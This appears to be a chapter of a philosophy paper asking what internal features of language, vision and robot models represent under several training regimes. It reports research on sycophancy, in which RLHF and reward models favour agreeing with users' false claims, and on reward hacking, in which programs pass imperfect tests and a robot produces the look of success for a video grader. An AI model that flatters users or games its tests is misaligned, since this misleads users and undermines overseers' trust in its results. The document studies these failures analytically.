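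## Training on ratings, images, bodies and environment rewards

Facts can also affect a model's weights without anyone writing them down. People rate a model's answers, cameras record what is in front of them, a robot lifts a cup or drops it, and a program passes or fails its tests. In all these cases, the training procedure receives only numbers. To work out what a feature could have the function of tracking, we have to ask what those numbers depended on.

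### What the raters knew

In preference fine-tuning, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers often use these choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r. In the most common version, the scores have to fit

Pr(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Further training then makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

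Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main argument on this stage. Companies tune chatbots for factual accuracy as well as helpfulness, and accuracy depends on how the world is. If internal states survive tuning because they help produce accurate answers, they have been selected for carrying information about the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* instead concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's features towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that the people who supply them can easily distort the truth.

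Which side is right depends partly on how raters go wrong. Suppose users ask a model whether a bridge is closed, and each includes a message thread in which people disagree about it. Raters judge 90 of 100 answers correctly. If the other 10 judgements are random slips, nothing in the threads predicts them, so the model does best by tracking whether the bridge is closed, which earns approval 90 times. But suppose the raters all trust whoever sounds most confident, and this misleads them in 10 threads. The model can learn to trust the most confident person too. A feature that tracks what raters will believe then earns approval 100 times, while one that tracks the bridge still earns it 90 times.

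When errors are random, a model can even become more accurate than its raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of this training, in which

new odds of answer 1 = old odds × e^(β(r₁ − r₂)).

β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If raters choose the true answer over a false one only 60% of the time, the difference in scores is about 0.41. If the model starts at even odds and β is 5, it will end up giving the true answer 88% of the time. Likewise, if raters are biased towards a false answer and choose it 60% of the time, the model will give that answer 88% of the time.

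On Neander's theory, the feature can represent the bridge's closure. CT allows the closure as a candidate because it helped to cause the messages, but rules out the rater's belief, which comes after the feature has activated. If the raters checked with the council, responding to the messages was useful as a means of responding to the closure, so by the distality principle the feature represents the closure. If they judged from the thread alone, their approval depended on what the thread suggested, and the feature represents nothing more distal than that. Schulte's theory, if we extend it to such features, also favours the closure when raters have checked, because the closure is present whenever the feature is correctly active, while the writers' beliefs vary from thread to thread.

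Millikan's theory supports the other side, because the feature's consumers succeed when the rater approves. That approval depends on the answer and the rater's beliefs, and once those are fixed, the state of the bridge makes no further difference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from every version of teleosemantics. On Neander's version, it holds only if raters know more than they learned from the text, and only for facts that can affect the prompt. This excludes the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, because that fact doesn't cause a user to ask about it.

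*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* raises a different objection, that pre-trained models are already impressive, so it would be odd if "a relatively marginal procedure" determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a model is has no bearing on whether it has content, since simple organisms have states with content and complex systems may lack them.

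The reply is sound, but a related worry is that fine-tuning may leave a feature unchanged and alter only how later layers use it. On Millikan's theory this is enough to change the feature's content, since its consumers now have a different function. On Neander's theory, the content depends on the response functions of the part of the network that produces the feature. If the ratings never changed that part, its response functions still come mainly from pre-training, and the ratings at most helped to preserve it.

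### Agreeing with the user

Some of raters' errors are systematic. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users when it ought to correct them. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models pick up this preference. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made agreement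 more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and rarer on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may like an answer that seems supportive even while knowing it is false, so that the reward follows the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's mistake, in which case the reward follows the rater's own belief. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the user's belief and the rater's are then the same.

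Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker preference for agreement than this research might suggest. In three sets of human choices, they compared how often people preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The overall differences were small, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate.

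| Comparisons | Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | Users of Chatbot Arena | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

A preference for agreeing with valid claims is not evidence of flattery, because a rater who cared only about truth would also have it. The last row is more informative. Chatbot Arena's voters are users comparing answers on an open platform, so their strong preference for agreement fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. But the three datasets also differ in their instructions and in the kinds of claims they contain. The same training method could therefore favour tracking the user's opinion with one set of raters but not with another.

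A feature that tracks the user's opinion would have a distal content on Neander's theory. The user's belief causes their words, which cause the feature to activate. If raters rewarded agreement, responding to the words was a means of responding to the belief, so the feature represents that *the user believes this*. Schulte's theory would probably assign the same content, because the belief is the nearest cause that different wordings share. Such a feature does not misrepresent anything when it is active for a user who sincerely believes something false, even if the model's answer is false as a result.

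There is some evidence that models respond to signs of who the user is. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. But a conversation with a different person also raised it, so the models were not simply matching their answers to the current user's views.

### Pixels as another proximal input

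A picture reaches a model as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. The grid stands between the model and a dog much as the retinal pattern stands between the toad and a worm. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore argue in their 2026 post that a model with image input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model from 2021, as an example of a system whose training may not make it represent the world. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, each of which produces a list of numbers. Training on batches of captioned pictures makes the lists more alike for a picture and the caption it came with, and less alike for mismatched pairs. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP represents the world because they see no clear pressure on it to track anything beyond what this matching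 needs.

How far the signal extends depends on who wrote the captions. Suppose 100 photographs seem to show dogs, but 10 actually show lifelike statues. If the captions were written by people who saw only the photographs, all 100 are "dog", and a feature that responds to the look of a dog matches every caption. A feature that somehow responded only to real dogs would miss 10. If the photographers wrote the captions, 10 are "statue". The model may be unable to tell from the pixels which 10 these are, but the look of a dog is now useful only as a guide to what stood in front of the camera.

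On Neander's theory, the feature therefore represents a dog-shaped object if the people who wrote the captions knew what was there, and a dog-like appearance in the picture if they did not. Her theory suits photographs better than text in one respect, because a dog in front of a camera triggers the feature without anyone forming a belief about dogs and putting it into words.

Schulte's theory also gives a distal content if the feature stays the same when the light or the viewpoint changes. But many training sets include drawings and cartoons, and people draw cartoon dogs without a dog present. Photographs and drawings of dogs share the appearance of a dog, so that appearance is the more likely content with such data. On Millikan's theory, the consumer is the step that compares a picture with captions. It succeeds when the right caption mentions a dog, so the content is about text even though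 the input is a picture.

Other systems, such as Flamingo, attach an image network to a trained language model whose weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the connection between the two. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that such a system inherits whatever content the language model had and that the connection adds nothing to it. This follows for the language model's features, whose training history is unchanged. But the connection has its own training history, which raises the same question about captions as CLIP does.

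### Lifting a cup

Using a language model to plan a robot's actions doesn't by itself change what the model's features represent. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and a separate controller carries them out. The language model gets no further training on whether the robot succeeds, so its weights stay the same even if the robot drops every cup it picks up. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to the content of the model's representations.

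*Vision-language-action models* combine these parts in a single model, which receives camera images, an instruction and often the robot's joint angles, and produces movements. Engineers usually begin by training it to imitate recordings of people operating the robot, which resembles next-token prediction with movements in place of words. The training signal then depends on how closely the model's movements match the recorded ones. If a person in a recording reached for a cup and knocked it over, the model gets a lower loss by copying that movement, unless somebody has removed the failures from the recordings.

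The signal changes when training rewards the outcome. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) describes a set-up in which the model receives images and joint angles and outputs seven numbers, six for moving and turning the gripper and one for opening or closing it. At the end of each attempt, the model gets a reward of 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it did not. If the task is to lift a cup, the reward depends on the robot's movement and the cup's position, so the pixels are ruled out as the represented content, as the retinal pattern was for the frog.

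Suppose the robot reaches 100 times for something that looks like a cup, but 20 of those times it is only a cup printed on the tablecloth. Reaching for a print earns no reward. If a second camera provides a cue to depth, training can strengthen the connections from that cue until the robot stops reaching for the prints. Captions written from the pictures would not have trained the model to use depth, because "cup" is a fair caption for both a real cup and a printed one.

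Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has used outcomes of this kind to improve its model π0.6, calling the new version π*0.6. Its method, Recap, starts with demonstrations, adds corrections from people watching the robot, and then has the robot learn from its own attempts. The last step more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks and cut failures by half or more. According to Amin (2026), the robot folded varied laundry in real homes for hours, assembled boxes in a factory and made espresso on a professional machine.

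These results show that feedback from the robot's own attempts changed the weights in ways that helped it handle real objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière take the π series as an example of training that selects some internal states because they help a system bring about a result in the world. The results measure what the robot can do, so they don't identify those states. Some of the training signal also came from people's demonstrations and corrections, which depend on what those people noticed.

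The theories now agree that the feature is about something outside the robot, but they disagree about what properties the feature attributes to it, as they did with the toad. On Neander's theory, the feature represents that a cup-shaped object is at a certain place. On Schulte's, it represents much the same thing, with a definite size, if the model combines joint angles with the image so that its output stays constant as the camera moves. On Millikan's, it represents that there is something there that the gripper can lift. If the cup is glued to the table, the feature is correct on Neander's and Schulte's theories and mistaken on Millikan's.

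If a person or another network uses video to assess whether a robot has lifted a cup, a gripper that stops between the camera and the cup may appear to be holding it. The reward then depends on how the scene looks in the video, so training could favour producing that appearance over lifting the cup.

### Programs that pass their tests

Tests can replace the rater when a model writes programs. The training procedure runs each program, compares its results with the expected results, and gives a reward if they match. No rater's belief affects any individual reward, although somebody had to write the tests.

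Imagine a model drafts 100 programs, 50 correct and 50 wrong. All the correct ones would pass the tests, and so would five of the wrong ones, because the tests don't include the inputs on which those five fail. The model submits a program whenever a certain feature is active. It receives a reward of +1 for each submitted program that passes and −1 for each that fails.

| When the feature is active | Rewards with these tests | Rewards with perfect tests |
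|---|---|---|
| For every program | 55 − 45 = 10 | 50 − 50 = 0 |
| For correct programs | 50 | 50 |
| For programs that would pass | 55 | 50 |

With these tests, training favours a feature that tracks passing. If every wrong program failed the tests, the last two features would be active for the same 50 programs and earn the same reward. As with the two cues that always agreed, we could then choose between them only with a theory of content.

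The three theories assign the feature different contents. On Millikan's theory, the feature represents that the program will pass, because passing earned the reward and correctness mattered only because it led to passing. Neander's theory excludes passing, because it happens after the feature has activated and can't have caused it. On her theory, the feature must represent some property of the program itself, and which one depends on how the feature works. Suppose we alter a correct program so that it fails only on an input that no test uses. If the feature responds to the program's general logic, it will switch off, which supports *correct* as its content. If it responds only to how the program handles typical test inputs, it will stay on.

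Schulte's theory would require the feature to stay the same across programs that do the same thing in different ways. If it does, his naturalness condition favours correctness, since "gives the right result" is less disjunctive than a list of the particular inputs used in the tests. With the imperfect tests, his theory no longer gives this answer, because training rewarded incorrect programs on five occasions.

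Shapira and colleagues say that when a test rewards the wrong thing, the failure is one of specification, since a properly specified test would have distinguished good outcomes from bad. That description is natural for an engineer, but it relies on what the engineer wanted, which an etiological theory can't use. If training rewarded the five wrong programs, the feature that tracks passing is doing what training selected it for.

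Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model in a way that raised its score from a grader but made it worse at the task. The grader was a language model that scored answers against written criteria. They started with 3,602 values drawn from real conversations and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a grader favour flattery, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps on criteria that emphasised one of these values, and compared it with the same model trained on criteria that suppressed that value.

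The models trained on the emphasised values wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often. The criteria favoured supportive answers, and a model could give one by agreeing with a false claim, although this did not help the user. The effect was small, and the researchers had looked for values that would produce it. Randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, like the imagined experiment with the foul wells, this one changed what the training could reward and then measured the result.

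### The same theories, different histories

For each kind of training, the table gives the likely content of one feature that the training favoured. Schulte's entries assume that the feature stays constant when its input varies.

| Training history | What success depended on | Neander | Schulte | Millikan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people who checked the facts | The rater's belief, which followed the facts | The bridge is closed | The bridge is closed | Raters will believe that the bridge is closed |
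| Ratings by people who favour agreement | Matching the user's opinion | The user believes this | The user believes this | Raters will approve of agreeing with this |
| Photographs and drawings, with captions written from the pictures | Matching the caption | The picture has the look of a dog | The picture has the look of a dog | The right caption mentions a dog |
| Robot attempts with a reward for lifting a cup | Lifting the cup | A cup-shaped object is there | A cup-shaped object of a certain size is there | Something the gripper can lift is there |
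| Programs with imperfect tests | Passing, whether or not the program is correct | The program handles typical test inputs correctly | The program handles typical test inputs correctly | The program will pass |
| Programs with perfect tests | Passing, which only correct programs do | The program is correct, if the feature responds to its general logic | The program is correct | The program will pass |
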